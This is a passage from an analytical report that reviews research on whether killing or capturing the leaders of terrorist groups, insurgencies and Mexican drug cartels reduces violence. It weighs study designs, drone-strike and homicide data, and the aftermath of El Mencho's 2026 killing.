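|---|---|---|
| Strong groups that ended | 24 of 80 | 4 of 20 |
| Weak groups that ended | 14 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
| All groups that ended | 38 of 100 | 52 of 100 |

The policy helped against both kinds of group, yet the totals make it look harmful.

Studies can also make removing leaders look more effective than it is. Suppose that removing leaders has no effect, but police mostly catch the leaders of weak groups because those groups have poor security. If 80 weak groups and 20 strong ones lose their leaders, 52 of these 100 groups will end, compared with 28 of the 100 others, so removing leaders will seem to make groups almost twice as likely to end.

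A researcher who knows which groups are strong can compare groups of similar strength and correctly estimate the effect of removing a leader. Price and Jordan both tried to do this using facts such as a group's age and size. But no dataset records whether a group's deputies were about to quarrel, or how many of its members were talking to the police.

The timing of strikes causes a similar problem. If a group usually carries out ten attacks a month and the government fires a missile at its leader after a month with twenty, attacks will probably fall back towards ten even if the missile misses.

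### Comparing hits with misses

One remedy is to compare successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones, as Johnston did. The government chose to target the leader in both cases, so that choice can't explain why the outcomes differ. If luck decided which attempts succeeded, later differences between the groups should come from the leader's removal.

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used this method to study national leaders in *Hit or Miss?* (2009). They collected 298 assassination attempts between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. They compared only the 251 attempts in which the attacker used his weapon. Some attempts failed narrowly. In 1939, for example, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded there.

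A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt. The death of a democratic leader had no such effect. Assassinations also tended to intensify small conflicts, and there was weaker evidence that they hastened the end of large ones.

Johnston adapted their design. One of his examples of luck is an alleged Russian plot against the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev. While police questioned a driver at a checkpoint, Russian agents hid explosives under the seats of his car. He drove it for weeks without knowing they were there. The driver was due to take Dudayev to a conference in Moscow, but shortly beforehand Dudayev's plans changed and he travelled with someone else.

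Whether an attempt removes the leader doesn't depend only on luck, though. In Johnston's data, raids and sweeps removed the leader in 64 per cent of cases and bombs in only 29 per cent. Troops can raid a camp only if they can reach it, so raids may be more common where the government is already winning. Johnston's second set of estimates adjusts for the method and the region, but this can't account for everything that makes an army more likely both to remove a leader and to win the war.

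Researchers check the assumption by testing whether conditions before the attempts differed between the two sets. This helps, but with a few dozen cases in each set, a real difference can easily be too small to distinguish from chance.

Some failed attempts to remove leaders are missing from the data. Johnston concedes that governments may want to hide these failures, but he argues that insurgents have good reason to publicise them because they make the government look incompetent. His argument seems right for an air strike but is less convincing for an ambush that the leader never noticed.

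Jordan raised a different objection, that a group whose leader escapes may have faced many attempts and lost earlier leaders, so it is poor evidence of how a group fares when its leadership stays intact. She thinks researchers also need to look at groups that never lost a leader, but that would bring back the problem of how governments choose their targets. Comparing hits and misses can show what changes if a particular attempt succeeds, but not whether the government should have started targeting leaders.

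### Drone strikes in Pakistan

*The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) applied the method to American drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas between 2004 and 2015. Rigterink started with 137 strikes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, had reported as aimed at people it called leaders. American officials have an incentive to exaggerate the importance of anyone they kill, so she kept only the targets whom a Stanford University project on militant groups also listed as leaders. That left 45 strikes, 15 of which killed their target. Ten of the leaders killed had survived an earlier strike.

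She followed thirteen groups month by month and compared how their attacks changed after a hit and after a miss. She adjusted for lasting differences between groups, for events that affected all of them in the same month, and for other drone strikes on the group. The last two adjustments matter because drone strikes became more accurate or better informed over time. The average miss took place in 2010 and the average hit in 2012, and terrorist attacks were increasing over this period.

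Groups that had lost a leader carried out 48 per cent more attacks in the second month than groups whose leader had escaped, 70 per cent more in the third and 53 per cent more in the sixth. Groups averaged about seven attacks a month after a miss, so these increases amount to roughly three to five extra attacks a month. The estimates for the other months were also above zero, but too imprecise to rule out chance. Rigterink found no clear effect of losing a leader after the seventh month, and no detectable effect of misses.

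Her explanation is that leaders restrain their followers. A leader who has been in the group a long time knows that some attacks cost it public support, while fighters often want more violence. To control them, he has to send messages and punish disobedience, which makes him easier to find. His successor has just seen what happens to a leader who gives himself away, so he may choose to stay safe and let the fighters do as they like.

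Several of her results fit this. After a hit, groups carried out more attacks that they didn't claim and were more likely to splinter or fight among themselves. The increase in attacks was larger for al-Qaeda and the Afghan Taliban, which she classes as having strong central control. But claimed attacks also increased, as one would expect if the groups wanted revenge or to show that they were still strong.

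Rigterink's main result depends heavily on which groups count as al-Qaeda. She included its branches, so al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula contributed 907 attacks and al-Qaeda in Iraq 637, while the central organisation contributed 30. When she counted only the central organisation and the branch in the Indian subcontinent, the effect disappeared. The extra attacks were mainly outside Pakistan and Afghanistan.

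Rigterink argues that the branches belong in the count because al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan tried to control them, and because the strikes were partly meant to reduce the branches' attacks. Killing those leaders may well have left distant commanders freer to attack. But Iraq and Yemen had their own wars in these years, and al-Qaeda accounts for six of the 15 hits. The result held when she allowed each group its own steady trend, but that doesn't account for a war that escalates suddenly. With only six hits, a little bad luck in the timing could produce a misleading result.

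Her study also can't measure how the threat of drone strikes affects attacks, as she acknowledges. Suppose fear of drones cuts a group's attacks from 15 a month to seven, and the death of its leader then raises them to 11. Comparing hits with misses would show an increase of more than half, because both sets of groups were already afraid. The campaign as a whole would still have cut attacks by four a month.

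This may be why other studies of the same campaign look more favourable. Rigterink describes two that generally found less violence in the tribal areas. Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi used the week-to-week timing of strikes, which depended partly on the weather, and Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore compared areas where American drones could and couldn't fly. Neither study could measure attacks elsewhere, where Rigterink found the increase, so a strike may reduce violence in the tribal areas but increase it in Yemen.

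### What the researcher counts

Even a perfect experiment could support opposite verdicts on removing leaders, depending on whether success is judged by the number of attacks or the number of deaths. *Leadership decapitation: volume and intensity of terrorist attacks*, a University of Texas thesis covering 42,000 attacks by 133 groups over 46 years, found that groups attacked more often after losing a leader but killed fewer people per attack. For example, if a group went from ten attacks with three deaths each to 14 attacks with two deaths each, its attacks would rise by 40 per cent but total deaths would fall from 30 to 28.

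Results also depend on how long after a leader's death a study counts attacks. Hepworth (2014), in *Terrorist retaliation*, examined more than 300 attacks around the deaths of four leaders of al-Qaeda and its branches, including Zarqawi and bin Laden. He found no retaliation within two months. Attacks were no more frequent, and in one of his calculations they became less deadly. Of the three months in which Rigterink found a clear increase, two fall after Hepworth's two-month window, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

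Some researchers study whom the groups attack. According to Rigterink, Max Abrahms and Jochen Mierau found in 2017 that killing leaders with drones led militants in Afghanistan and Pakistan to attack more civilians. They had to treat all the groups as one, so they couldn't tell whether a particular group had changed.

Rigterink reports that her results agree with theirs, but her evidence on this point is weak. The groups she studied averaged 5.07 attacks a month, 5.06 of them on targets she counts as civilian, so that category includes nearly all attacks. After a leader's death, attacks in a narrower category, private citizens and their property, did increase, but attacks on military targets increased at least as sharply. Her data therefore don't show a clear shift towards civilians.

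A war may also stop and start again. Kirssa Cline Ryckman studied civil wars between 1989 and 2014, and Peace Science Digest's *Is Leadership Decapitation Effective at Sustainably Ending Civil War?* summarises her results. She found 54 cases in which a government killed or captured a rebel leader. In 30 of them the war ended that year or the next. She then checked whether the same two sides were fighting again within three years.

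Removing the leader made a war more likely to end, mainly because the rebels became inactive. Overall, it made no difference to whether the war resumed. No war resumed when the government had both removed the leader and won a military victory. When the rebels had just become inactive, removing the leader reduced the risk only slightly. Ryckman therefore advises governments to keep watching a rebel group that has stopped fighting, since it may be regrouping.

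Ryckman found no effect of removing leaders on the chance of government victory, whereas Johnston found a large one. This may be partly because they defined victory differently. Johnston counted any campaign that ended on terms favouring the government as a success, which could include wars that Ryckman classed as ending through inactivity. Their data also cover different years. If the definitions are the main reason for the disagreement, both studies show that removing a leader helps to stop the fighting, but only Ryckman's shows whether the peace is likely to last.

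### Arrest, killing and negotiation

Most statistical studies find no clear difference between arresting a leader and killing him, although Johnston's results favoured killing. Erdoğdu argues in *Leadership decapitation in civil war* (2025) that researchers have missed an important difference because they measure violence and ignore negotiations. A leader in prison can still give orders, and the state can bargain with him.

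Abdullah Öcalan founded the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) and began its insurgency against Turkey in 1984. Turkish agents captured him in Kenya in February 1999. The PKK at first responded with a wave of attacks, which Öcalan opposed, but in May its commanders declared that they would follow his strategy. Johnston lists the capture among the clear successes of leadership decapitation because the PKK soon declined steeply.

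Erdoğdu explains the decline differently. A captured leader wants to bargain, but neither he nor the government knows whether his followers will still obey him. He can test their obedience, and demonstrate it to the government, by giving an order they will hate. In August 1999 Öcalan called a ceasefire and told the PKK's fighters to leave Turkey. They mostly obeyed, even though the army killed close to 500 of them as they withdrew. Thousands of others left the organisation.

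The government did not negotiate in return. According to Erdoğdu, this gave Öcalan a reason to restart the war. He needed to pressure the state quickly, because the longer he stayed in prison, the more power the commanders in the mountains were likely to gain at his expense. He backed the hardliners against a more popular faction that wanted to stop fighting, and the PKK ended its ceasefire in June 2004. By 2012 the conflict was more violent than in any year since his arrest.

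When the government did negotiate, it had to deal with both Öcalan and the commanders. Erdoğdu thinks this made agreement harder, but acknowledges he can't show that it caused the peace process to collapse in 2015. He concludes that Öcalan's arrest helped end the conflict in the short run but was counterproductive later.

Later events complicate the second half of that conclusion. In February 2025 Öcalan called on the PKK to disband, and in May it announced that it would. He could not have made that appeal if he had been killed instead of arrested. So the arrest looks like a success if judged in 2000, a failure in 2012 and possibly a success again in 2025. Much of the change came from what the Turkish government did after the arrest.

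Killing a leader can prevent peace talks. Hakimullah Mehsud, who led the Pakistani Taliban, was reportedly ready to negotiate when an American drone killed him in 2013. Rigterink recounts that the Pakistani Taliban then split over whether to negotiate, and its attacks increased sharply.

These are single cases, and nobody knows what would have happened if Turkey had killed Öcalan or Pakistan had jailed Mehsud. Comparing many arrests with many killings brings back the problem of selection. Erdoğdu notes that an arrest usually requires better intelligence and puts soldiers at greater risk, so states that can make arrests may be in a stronger position to begin with. His argument also applies only to groups that a state might negotiate with, so it is of little use against a small, secret group with no public support.

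### Whether other groups are deterred

Removing one group's leader might frighten the leaders of other groups, an effect called general deterrence. The studies so far would miss this benefit. Worse, if groups that kept their leaders also became more cautious, comparing them with groups that lost theirs would make the policy look less effective than it was.

In a 2018 article, Yasutaka Tominaga tested whether killing or capturing a terrorist leader affects other groups, using Price's data and the Global Terrorism Database for 1970 to 2008. According to *How Killing One Militant Can Deter Others*, a summary of the article, other groups carried out fewer operations after a state captured a leader, and the fall was larger among the captured leader's allies. Killings had no such effect, despite the summary's title.

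Tominaga interprets the fall as a response to a signal that the state is strong and determined. According to the summary, killing often involves less risk to the state, for example when it uses drones, so a killing might be a weaker sign of its resolve. But the data end in 2008, before most of the drone campaign. The result for allies has other possible explanations. They may have relied on the captured leader for weapons, training or money, or feared what he would tell his interrogators. Either could reduce their attacks without changing their view of the state.

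Bin Laden's death should have been a good test of whether killing a leader deters attacks, because militants around the world heard about it. In *The heterogeneous repercussions of killing Osama bin Laden on global terrorism patterns*, Daren Fisher and Michael Becker examined attacks from November 2007 to May 2014 and found no deterrent effect, either on terrorism worldwide or on al-Qaeda. In *Successful for whom?* (2025), they found that his killing coincided with a global increase in deaths from terrorism. Deaths rose in many countries, including some where they had been falling, but not in all.

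The whole increase should not be attributed to the raid, because Syria's civil war began within weeks of it and American troops left Iraq at the end of the same year. Bin Laden's death is also a single case, with no set of failed attempts to compare it with. The two studies count against the claim that killing him deterred terrorists in general, but they can't show that his death caused more people to die.

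### Where the designs agree

Some findings hold across different methods. Johnston and Ryckman used different data and comparisons, and both found that civil wars were more likely to end soon after the rebels lost a leader. Price and Jordan agree that young groups are more vulnerable than old ones. Many groups in each dataset also kept fighting, including 24 of the 54 in Ryckman's and 91 of the 131 in Price's after two years.

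The effect on violence depends much more on the study's design. Johnston found a drop in attacks only after he added controls. Attacks didn't change in Hepworth's data, and they rose in Rigterink's and in the Texas thesis. Studies also disagree about whether removing a leader helps the government win, and whether the government should kill or capture him.

These studies are so small that they can reliably detect only large effects. In an average year, about 9 per cent of the campaigns Johnston studied ended. If removing a leader raised this to 19 per cent, a valuable improvement, a simple comparison would need about 185 successful attempts and 185 failures to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Johnston had 46 successes and 72 failures, and Rigterink had 15 and 30. When a study this small does find a clear result, it often overestimates the effect.

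Adding countries isn't simple. Rigterink left out Yemen and Somalia because nearly all the American strikes there were aimed at a single group, so she couldn't use a second group to account for other changes. Unattributed attacks are another weakness. She ran simulations that assigned them to groups, and 88 per cent still showed a significant effect in at least one month, but that is a lower standard than the three months in her main result.

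Governments probably hold the best data. An air force that keeps a list of approved targets knows when it added each name, which strikes it attempted, and which it cancelled because of cloud or a mechanical fault. Comparing leaders who were killed with leaders who survived because of such a cancellation would be much closer to a randomized experiment than anything researchers can build from news reports. The records would also include failed strikes that nobody announced.

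Records from inside the groups would help explain the results. If Rigterink is right, a new leader's letters should contain many complaints about commanders who ignore him. *Were Drone Strikes Effective* studies internal al-Qaeda letters, but they cover only one organisation, and they end with the raid that killed bin Laden, so they can't show how well his successor kept control.

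## Whether violence falls or spreads when a cartel boss is removed

Between 2006 and 2012 the Mexican government killed or captured more than 25 cartel bosses and 160 of their lieutenants, according to *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015). Drug-related violence rose by almost 300 per cent over the same years. Critics blamed the captures, while the government's defenders replied that it was acting where violence was already rising. Mexico records homicides every month in more than 2,400 municipalities, so researchers can test these claims in more detail than they can for most terrorist campaigns.

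President Felipe Calderón began the campaign in December 2006 by sending 6,500 federal troops to his home state of Michoacán. In March 2009 his government published a list of its 37 most wanted drug lords, and by January 2011 it had killed or captured 20 of them. The government seized 20 per cent less cocaine than the previous government had and destroyed 38 per cent less of the marijuana and poppy crop.

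### Why somebody takes the boss's place

Arresting a boss does not reduce the demand for drugs. Whoever controls a port or a border crossing can still smuggle through it or charge other traffickers to use it.

Suppose a cartel boss makes $2 million a month from a crossing and usually lasts two years, earning $48 million in total. If a crackdown cuts the usual tenure to six months, the job still pays $12 million, while a lieutenant on $50,000 a month would earn $300,000 in the same time. Many lieutenants might refuse such a dangerous promotion, but the cartel needs only one to accept.

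If removing a boss interrupted the supply of drugs, prices would rise and smuggling routes would become more valuable. Something similar may have happened after Colombia began seizing more cocaine in 2006. Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo, cited by Calderón and colleagues, found that the seizures raised cocaine prices and gave Mexican cartels more reason to fight over routes near the US border.

The political scientist Charles Brockett studied the removal of trafficking leaders in Colombia, Guatemala and Mexico. According to Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn’t reduce drug flows or violence* (2026), he found that large trafficking groups broke apart but that the flow of drugs stayed stable, or dipped and then recovered. Successors can now also inherit cartel businesses other than drugs. *The Limits of Decapitation*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, lists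 fuel theft, illegal mining and migrant smuggling among the activities of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG).

CJNG itself grew out of earlier removals. InSight Crime's *Jalisco Cartel New Generation (CJNG)* (2026) traces it to the Milenio Cartel, which broke up after a series of killings, arrests and internal splits.

### Four routes to more violence

A vacancy can be filled peacefully, but Calderón and colleagues give four reasons why it might not be. They describe a cartel in which local cells earn money and pass it up to lieutenants, who each oversee a region and answer to the kingpin. The lieutenants also choose the "plaza heads", who run the business in each town and appoint the gunmen and lookouts there.

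When a kingpin is removed, his lieutenants may fight over his post. He had almost total control over them, and there may be nobody else they all obey.

Rival cartels may attack too. Two cartels can't ask a court to enforce an agreement about territory, so peace lasts only while each expects to lose more than it would gain from a war. Losing a boss weakens one side, so the other can expect to lose less by fighting. The fighting should be worst in places valuable to traffickers, such as towns with a port, airport or border crossing.

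Local cells may also begin to prey on the public. Moving drugs over long distances requires coordination from above, and a cell that has lost its contacts may find kidnapping or extortion easier. This explanation assumes that the bosses had been holding the cells back, and Calderón and colleagues have only anecdotal evidence that they had. An arrest can also reduce this kind of crime if it removes the man who was encouraging it. In Tijuana, one faction of the local cartel favoured kidnapping, while the other had political and business connections in the city and wanted to concentrate on drugs. After the authorities arrested the head of the kidnapping faction in January 2010, his rival regained control and restrained the cells.

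Finally, the cartel may retaliate against the state, either to show its strength or in the hope that the government will blame a rival. Calderón and colleagues had too few recorded cases of such attacks to test the idea.

*How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, an article on Mexican trafficking groups, argues that losing a leader should weaken a criminal group and temporarily reduce violence before the group fragments.

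### Homicides after captures from 2006 to 2010

Calderón and colleagues studied the removal of 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants in 73 municipalities between December 2006 and December 2010. To estimate how many homicides would have occurred without the removals, they built a "synthetic control" for each municipality, a weighted average of places without a removal, chosen to match the municipality's homicide trend over the previous five and a half years.

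Suppose the best match for a town is a weighted average of two others, 60 per cent town A and 40 per cent town B. In the month after the capture, A has 10 homicides and B has 20, so the town would be expected to have 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 without the capture. If it has 19, the estimated effect of the capture is five more homicides, an increase of 36 per cent.

The government's count of drug-related killings began only in December 2006, and local officials may have misclassified some deaths. Calderón and colleagues therefore used death certificates for men aged 15 to 39, because killings in this group tracked the official count most closely. They left out Ciudad Juárez, a border city with about a fifth of the country's drug-related killings, because no combination of other places resembled it.

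In the six months after a leader was removed in a municipality, homicides of men aged 15 to 39 were 36.5 per cent higher there than in its synthetic control, and homicides of everyone else were 34 per cent higher. Both estimates stayed above zero in the next six months but were too imprecise to rule out chance. In neighbouring municipalities, homicides of people other than men aged 15 to 39 rose by about 30 per cent between the seventh and twelfth months. Calderón and colleagues think this delayed increase came from cells that nobody controlled any more.

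Removing a lieutenant made no clear difference to violence in the place where it happened, but violence seemed to rise in neighbouring municipalities with a port, an airport or another transport link useful to traffickers. Calderón and colleagues estimated that, relative to neighbouring municipalities without such links, drug-related deaths there rose by 52 per cent in the first six months after a lieutenant's removal and 165 per cent after a leader's. Adding the estimated change in the municipalities without such links gives total increases of about 60 and 86 per cent. The result for leaders was statistically significant only in the government's data.

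Other researchers have rerun Calderón and colleagues' code on the original data and reproduced 13 of the 15 claims they checked. The other two failed on small points, including a mismatch in the sample size. So the calculations are mostly sound, but the estimates for leaders come from only 13 municipalities.

Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, looked only at the first capture in each of the five cartels, or alliances of cartels, that existed when the campaign began. These captures took place at different times between August 2007 and December 2008. They used automated searches of news sites and blogs to work out where each cartel operated. They then compared homicides in places linked to a captured man with homicides elsewhere, adjusting for permanent differences between municipalities and for national and state trends.

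| Municipalities | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the capture took place | 80% more | 64% more | 79% more |
| Next to it, with the same cartel | 28% more† | 17% more† | 4% fewer† |
| Further away, with the same cartel | 7% more | 9% more† | 18% more |
| Next to it, without that cartel | 5% fewer† | 10% fewer | 7% fewer† |

*† Not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.*

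The increases were concentrated among working-age men, as one would expect if most of the victims were involved in the drug trade. Domestic violence didn't change, which suggests that these places hadn't become more violent in general.

Lindo and Padilla-Romo estimate that the five captures led to 11,626 additional homicides by the end of 2010, about 17 per cent of all homicides since 2007. The national homicide rate rose by 130 per cent between 2006 and 2010, and they attribute 36 percentage points of that rise, or roughly a quarter of it, to the captures.

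Five captures are a small basis for such a large total. When Lindo and Padilla-Romo left out one cartel at a time, the estimated increase in the first six months at the place of capture ranged from 61 to 175 per cent. But the automated searches probably missed some places where the cartels operated, and the researchers note that such errors would make the effect look smaller than it is.

### How far the two studies agree

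Both teams found that homicides rose sharply where the government removed a cartel boss. The Cato Institute notes that the teams worked independently, but they used the same national death records for mostly the same years, so the second study is only a partial check on the first.

Calderón and colleagues found a clear increase in violence for six months, while Lindo and Padilla-Romo found an increase that lasted more than a year. One reason for the difference may be that a first capture often leads to others. Lindo and Padilla-Romo deliberately included the effects of any later captures in their estimate, whereas Calderón and colleagues counted each removal separately.

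The two studies also define a kingpin differently. Three of the five captured men in Lindo and Padilla-Romo's study were lieutenants who ran a state or region, while Calderón and colleagues found no clear local increase in violence after lieutenants were removed. A regional commander whose capture was his cartel's first loss of the war may have been unusually important.

As with terrorist groups, the choice of targets could mislead researchers. Alejandro Poiré, who was President Calderón's security spokesman, and María Teresa Martínez argued in 2011 that the government tended to intervene where cartels were already fighting. Both research teams checked for this and found no unusual rise in homicides just before a capture. But a cartel can split before the violence starts. If one faction then betrays the boss to the authorities, the split may cause both his capture and the killings that follow,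 without any rise in homicides beforehand.

### Sinaloa after El Mayo

This is close to what happened in Sinaloa. In July 2024 the sons of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, known as Los Chapitos, kidnapped their father's former partner, El Mayo Zambada, and flew him to the United States, where he was arrested. The war that followed divided the Sinaloa Cartel, a confederation of criminal groups, between Los Chapitos and Zambada's followers, Los Mayos.

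RUSI says the conflict had been building quietly for years. The betrayal would probably have led to a war even if Zambada's kidnappers had killed him instead of delivering him to the Americans. The case shows how violent a cartel's break-up can be, but it is poor evidence of what happens when a government removes the boss of a united cartel.

In May 2025 ACLED, a project that records political violence around the world, saw few signs that the government's response had meaningfully weakened Mexico's criminal groups. As the war in Sinaloa grew, ACLED recorded at least 116 violent acts by armed groups there in the third quarter of 2024, double the previous quarter's total, and 330 in the fourth. In 2025 violence rose by 21 per cent in Baja California and 50 per cent in Sonora, where allies of the two factions fought over routes to the United States.

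The security forces arrested hundreds of people from both sides. Miguel Calderón, who works for a citizens' security group in Sinaloa, told Verza that the factions replaced those arrested with younger and younger recruits. Smaller groups changed sides. Fausto Isidro Meza Flores, whom the authorities captured in November 2026, had supported Los Chapitos before joining Zambada's followers.

### Jalisco after El Mencho

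Mexican forces used American intelligence to find and kill CJNG's leader, El Mencho, on 22 February 2026. His cartel retaliated within hours. In *Decentralised Activation, Not Coordinated Campaign*, Díaz-Cayeros (2026) counted about 370 incidents in 25 states, although other accounts give about 20 states. Gunmen killed at least 25 members of the National Guard. Díaz-Cayeros and his co-authors had been unable to measure this kind of retaliation against the state in 2015.

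Díaz-Cayeros, who used Anthropic's AI model Claude for the analysis, found three kinds of response to the killing. In Jalisco, Zacatecas and Guanajuato, where CJNG is strong, armed cells ambushed security forces within two hours. Elsewhere, cells blocked highways and burned vehicles almost as quickly. Attacks on shops and banks, mostly around Mexico City and in the south, did not peak until 15 to 18 hours afterwards, which suggests that local commanders had seen the news and decided to join in.

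He then tested whether the violence had spread from place to place, as it might if orders were passing down a chain of command. Incidents were tightly clustered in the first two hours, but the clustering was gone by the sixth hour. He concludes that the cells probably received a single signal and then acted on their own, like branches of a franchise.

The data are incomplete. Díaz-Cayeros estimates that his two sources recorded between 20 and 65 per cent of events, depending on the type. They listed 12 attacks on OXXO convenience stores, for example, while the chain's owner reported damage to more than 200 stores.

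He warned that CJNG might break into factions fighting over Jalisco and the Pacific coast. This had not happened by late 2026. In October, Vanguardia's *Descartan en EU fractura de CJNG, tras muerte de 'El Mencho'* (2026) reported that American analysts thought the cartel had avoided a split, although government pressure had weakened it somewhat.

The United States identified El Mencho's stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González, as the cartel's new leader. In July, Dittmar, Bonello and Asmann (2026) suggested in *US Names El Mencho's Successor* that the cartel might have other plans. But in November, Verza described Valencia González as the leader and the succession as peaceful.

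The government may have reduced the risk of a war within the cartel partly by helping Valencia González take control of it. Many people feared a fight between him and Audias Flores Silva, another senior commander, but Mexican forces arrested Flores Silva two months after El Mencho's death. The security analyst David Saucedo told Verza that later arrests of regional leaders also indirectly strengthened Valencia González.

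CJNG had other advantages over the Sinaloa Cartel. Saucedo describes it as a pyramid rather than a confederation. Its strongest rival was already split by infighting. Valencia González, the stepson, has a claim to lead that other commanders can accept, because his father founded the Milenio Cartel. And as far as anyone knows, no faction of CJNG had handed El Mencho to the authorities. Any of these could explain why CJNG held together, and two cases aren't enough to show which mattered most.

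### Recorded violence in 2026

ACLED recorded 3,693 incidents of violence by criminal and other armed groups from January to August 2026, excluding clashes with the security forces. That was 19 per cent fewer than the 4,545 in the same months of 2025. Another published count of the same data gives 3,807 and 4,906, a fall of 22 per cent. But 2025 was unusually violent because of the war in Sinaloa, and the fall from the same months of 2024 was only 10 per cent.

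| Area | Change from 2025 | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 19% fewer incidents | Disappearances and extortion have not fallen |
| Jalisco | 41% fewer | Violence was already falling in 2025 |
| Sinaloa | 29% fewer | Violence doubled in Mazatlán and rose fivefold in Escuinapa |
| Michoacán | 15% fewer | Violence spread to new municipalities |
| Morelos | 78% more | The rise followed raids on local extortion gangs |

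Nobody has tested whether the government's operations caused these changes. In Jalisco, violence fell by 21 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while El Mencho was still alive, so his death can't explain the whole decline. CJNG also has few rivals there, so it can avoid attention for a few months, which a cartel fighting for territory can't do. CJNG has kept fighting in Michoacán and Baja California, so the calm in Jalisco doesn't mean that the cartel has collapsed.

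The count also leaves out much of what happened in February, including property damage, such as vehicles burned at roadblocks, and attacks on the National Guard, which are classed as clashes. It records the number of incidents but not the number of deaths in each.

Criminals can also make violence harder to see by hiding bodies, which attract the police and the press when left in the street. A victim who is only reported missing may never appear in the homicide figures. About 128,000 people were missing in Mexico by June 2025, and the discovery of mass graves and cremation ovens in Jalisco that March made many Mexicans distrust the official homicide count. Suppose a cartel kills 100 people a month and hides 20 of the bodies. If it kills the same number the next year but hides 50, recorded homicides will fall from 80 to 50 a month.

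Some groups now attack from a distance. ACLED recorded at least 54 drone strikes by armed groups in 2026, mainly in Sinaloa and Michoacán. Michoacán also had at least 33 incidents involving mines and other remote explosives by August, about as many as in all of 2025. These weapons let a gang hold farmland and extort avocado and lime growers while exposing fewer of its members to the army.

The increase in Morelos is awkward for the government because it followed action against local gangs. In July 2025 the authorities arrested members of an extortion gang in Yautepec, and in October they caught the leader of another in Cuautla. By August 2026, violence in Yautepec had reached almost twice the total for all of 2025, and violence in Cuautla had reached five times its 2025 total. The arrests may have let rivals compete for the extortion business, although many gangs in Morelos were already fighting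 over it.

### The case for removing bosses anyway

Defenders of the operation against El Mencho say that leaving CJNG's leaders alone would have been worse. Wilson Center's *The Killing of “El Mencho”* argues that the cartel routinely used spectacular violence, including public executions and mass arson, and that sparing its leaders for the sake of stability would have taught criminals that the state was afraid of them. On this view, a cartel can at any time end a peace that depends on its restraint.

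The operation also showed that the Mexican state could plan a difficult raid without the cartel learning of it, after El Mencho had avoided capture for more than ten years. The Wilson Center sees the short retaliation as a sign that CJNG can disrupt the country but can't sustain a fight against the government. The cartel may also have stopped because it had made its point and wanted to get back to business.

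President Claudia Sheinbaum's policy is broader than the kingpin strategy of 2006. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the four pillars of her policy as a stronger National Guard, better intelligence and investigation, anti-poverty measures, and closer coordination between levels of government. The authorities have targeted cartels' finances and regional commanders as well as their bosses. By mid-June 2026 they had also arrested 85 current and former officials in an anti-corruption operation.

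Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution told Verza that targeting the middle operational ranks was "far more effective" than pursuing only the bosses. Middle managers know the routes, suppliers and corrupt officials, and removing many of them at once could leave a new boss with little to command. Meza Flores, for example, was known for his ability to corrupt local authorities.

The evidence for Felbab-Brown's view is mixed. Removing lieutenants did less harm than removing leaders in the places Calderón and colleagues studied, but violence seemed to rise in nearby transport hubs. In Morelos, a sharp increase in violence followed raids on local leaders. Attacking a cartel's finances might avoid some of these problems because it doesn't leave a post vacant, but neither homicide study tested that.

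Lindo and Padilla-Romo acknowledge that removing a boss may be justified even if it causes more killings in the short term. The war on drugs was also meant to establish the rule of law, and its long-term effects might differ from those they could observe. A government that makes this argument should still be able to show that extortion, corruption or cartel control has declined. Felbab-Brown said in November that Mexico had not recovered territory from the cartels, broken their hold on businesses and politicians, or stopped the flow of drugs north.

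### Whether the decline will last

If CJNG followed the pattern Calderón and colleagues found, most of the additional killings should have come by late August 2026. ACLED's figures for Jalisco run to 28 August and show no statewide rise in killings of that kind. Lindo and Padilla-Romo found effects that lasted longer and grew in distant municipalities after the first year, so the figures for 2027 will be a better test.

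Much depends on whether CJNG's regional commanders remain loyal to Valencia González. Vision of Humanity, which publishes research on peace, warns that turf wars could return if they challenge him or if CJNG's reported alliance with Los Chapitos breaks down. El Mencho reportedly oversaw that alliance himself. Early warnings would be CJNG members murdering a series of their own commanders, or commanders keeping money they used to send to the leadership.

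Homicides and disappearances both need to fall to show that violence has declined. If only homicides fall, the cartels may just be hiding more bodies. Extortion is another useful sign, because a gang that controls a town can collect money from its shops and farms without killing many people. Many victims don't report extortion, so researchers would need surveys of businesses as well as police records.

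The comparison should also cover whole regions. In Sinaloa, violence fell in the state capital, Culiacán, but rose in the south of the state. If violence shifted between states in the same way, a policy could look successful wherever the government had sent the most troops. In May 2026, more than 13,000 federal personnel were in Sinaloa and more than 12,500 were in Michoacán. If violence stays low after many of them leave, it will be much harder to argue that it fell only because criminals were waiting for the soldiers to go.

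## How fast lost parts are replaced in networks and copied software

The Jalisco cartel filled El Mencho's post without an internal war, and the Islamic State wrote rules so that it could keep replacing its leaders. How much a removal hurts a group therefore depends partly on the group's replacement rate, or how fast it replaces the leaders, members or copies it loses. The best-known mathematical work on attacking networks did not account for replacement.

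### Networks that break when they lose their hubs

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási of the University of Notre Dame compared two computer-generated networks. Each had 10,000 members, called nodes, and 20,000 links between them. The first network's links were random, so most nodes had about four. The second grew one node at a time, and new nodes tended to link to nodes that already had many links. A node with forty links was ten times as likely to gain a new one as a node with four. This produces a "scale-free" network, in which most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many.

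The physicists removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between those that remained. In the scale-free network, removing 5 per cent of nodes at random did not change the average, because most nodes have few links. Removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled it. In the random network, it hardly mattered which nodes they removed.

The random network broke into fragments after losing about 28 per cent of its nodes. The scale-free network broke up at 18 per cent if the hubs went first, but if it lost nodes at random, it held together until about 75 per cent were gone. A map of the internet with 6,209 nodes broke up after losing the best-connected 3 per cent.

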